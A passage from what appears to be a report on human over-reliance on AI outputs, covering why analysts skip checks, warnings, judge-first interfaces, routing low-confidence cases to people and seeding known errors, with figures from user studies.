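The result shows that a short lesson can improve working analysts' judgments. But the analysts weren't checking an AI's conclusions, and the lesson mainly helped them stop calling real photographs fake. If training on panels had a similar effect, analysts would reject fewer correct conclusions without necessarily catching many more wrong ones.

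### Why reviewers skip checks

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people skip checks because checking takes effort and often seems to bring little benefit. On this account, people weigh the effort of working through a task or an explanation against the downsides of accepting the AI's answer, so over-reliance isn't a fixed weakness of human thinking.

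A simple calculation captures the idea. Let p be the share of the AI's conclusions that are right, q the chance that a check exposes an error if there is one, L the loss from a missed error, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × q × L > c

Suppose a missed error adds two hours of later work, and a check has a 50% chance of exposing it. If the model is right 80% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 120 = 12 minutes, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. If the model improves to 95%, the average saving falls to 3 minutes. A reviewer could therefore reasonably check less as the model improves.

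In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. Explanations that were harder to understand helped less, and people relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake. These results fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to make verification easier. Analysts have no reason to spend a minute reading a heat map that doesn't help them check the AI's answer.

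The account fits the Sandia participants who accepted false alarms quickly, since they earned $2 for the whole session and nobody told them whether their answers were right. It explains less about the people who searched for an unmarked T and didn't find it, because they made the effort to check but were unlikely to succeed. Financial incentives don't always prevent over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking participants still relied too much on the AI's verdict when they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

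Whether analysts check a result also depends on who bears the loss from an error. A missed error may do the agency far more harm than the loss of two hours, but the analyst mainly sees her own queue of unfinished cases. Holding her personally accountable for errors brings her incentives closer to the agency's. If the agency also counts how many cases she finishes each day, it gives her a reason to skip the checks it wants her to make.

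### Warnings and instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell people to be careful. Matzen and colleagues tested several versions of this instruction in the letter task. Warning people to look out for missed targets didn't help them find more. A general warning about model errors worked somewhat better than just telling people to classify every image correctly. With the 80% accurate detector, for example, people given the general warning found 35% of the missed targets, while those given the plain instruction found 20%.

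Another group read that identifying the images with no target was the most important part of the task. They spent more time on images without a box, and with the 70% accurate detector they found 51% of the targets it missed, compared with 28% under the plain instruction. The advantage was smaller with more accurate detectors. Still, giving analysts a specific task, such as confirming that a plant marked "idle" shows no activity, may be more useful than reminding them that the model can be wrong.

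### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A stronger remedy is to make the reviewer commit to an answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs with 199 people who chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. In the first design, people made a choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In the others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing the suggestion and an explanation.

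People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An agency that chose the interface its analysts liked best could therefore reject the one that helped them catch the most errors. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't.

In the letter task, people who had no boxes found 74% of all targets, while people with the 90% accurate detector found 52% of the ones it missed. This suggests that judging first might help analysts find targets the model missed, because they search the whole image before any mark appears.

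An analyst who reaches a correct answer on her own may still abandon it after seeing the AI's. In a recent experiment on how people update their judgments after receiving AI advice, participants' final answers agreed with wrong advice about 61% of the time, whether they saw only the prediction or the prediction with SHAP scores. Participants shifted towards wrong advice less often when the information was revealed in stages, but the statistical evidence for this was limited and overall accuracy didn't improve.

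The main drawback of having analysts examine every image before seeing the AI's answer is time, because the agency would lose the first pass by machine that Pierson wants. It could reserve the procedure for cases where a missed error would be most serious, or apply it to a random sample. The sample would also provide the initial answers needed to measure how often analysts abandon a correct judgment because the AI disagrees.

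### Sending uncertain cases to people

An agency can save time by letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and giving analysts the rest. This raised overall accuracy in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, and it should also make each check more worthwhile. Their fact-checker erred more than three times as often on low-confidence sentences as on average, so by the formula above, checking one of them is worth more than three times as much as checking an average sentence.

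But people would miss many of the errors. The study's figures imply that the fact-checker was wrong about roughly 236 of its 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 low-confidence sentences. The other 125 or so, more than half, were among the sentences the AI would decide alone. If people only have time to check 280 sentences, the low-confidence ones may be the best choice, but estimating how many errors remain also requires checking a random sample of the confident answers.

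This works only if the confidence score is lower when the classifier is more likely to be wrong. If the plant classifier gives a boiler's plume the same high score as kiln exhaust, neither image will fall below the threshold and go to an analyst.

### Seeding known errors

An agency can directly measure how often analysts catch the system's errors by placing cases with known answers among the real ones. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that the weapon wasn't real. For the cement plant system, the agency could insert old images of plants whose true status it later learned, along with the wrong conclusion the system gave at the time.

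The agency needs a fair number of seeded errors to measure how often analysts catch them. If an analyst rejects 5 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 24% to 76%. If she rejects 20 of 40, it still runs from about 35% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% with an old panel to 60% with a new one, the agency would need nearly 400 seeded errors with each panel, spread over many analysts.

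The seeded errors should also resemble the system's real ones. Changing "idle" to "operating" on the screen would leave the wrong heat map beside the conclusion, as in the Sandia experiments on documents and spam. It is better to use real past errors with their original panels, although these will include only errors that someone discovered. The test may therefore leave out the errors that are hardest to notice, which would make analysts look better than they are.

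Seeding may also change the behaviour it measures. In one of Matzen and colleagues' experiments with a 90% accurate detector, people caught 89% of false alarms when false alarms made up two-thirds of the detector's errors, but only 50% when they made up one-third. With the higher share of false alarms, people also found more of the missed targets (44% compared with 26%), though that difference wasn't statistically significant. A few obvious errors may keep analysts alert to others. If so, analysts will catch a larger share of errors during a test than after seeding stops, and the agency would have to keep seeding to keep the benefit.

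Seeding cases would permanently take up some of analysts' time and risk letting a false conclusion slip into a real report. The agency would have to reveal and remove each seeded case before anyone else could act on it. Airport software can do this within seconds of the screener's decision, but an intelligence analyst may discuss a case with colleagues or cite it elsewhere before she has finished with it.
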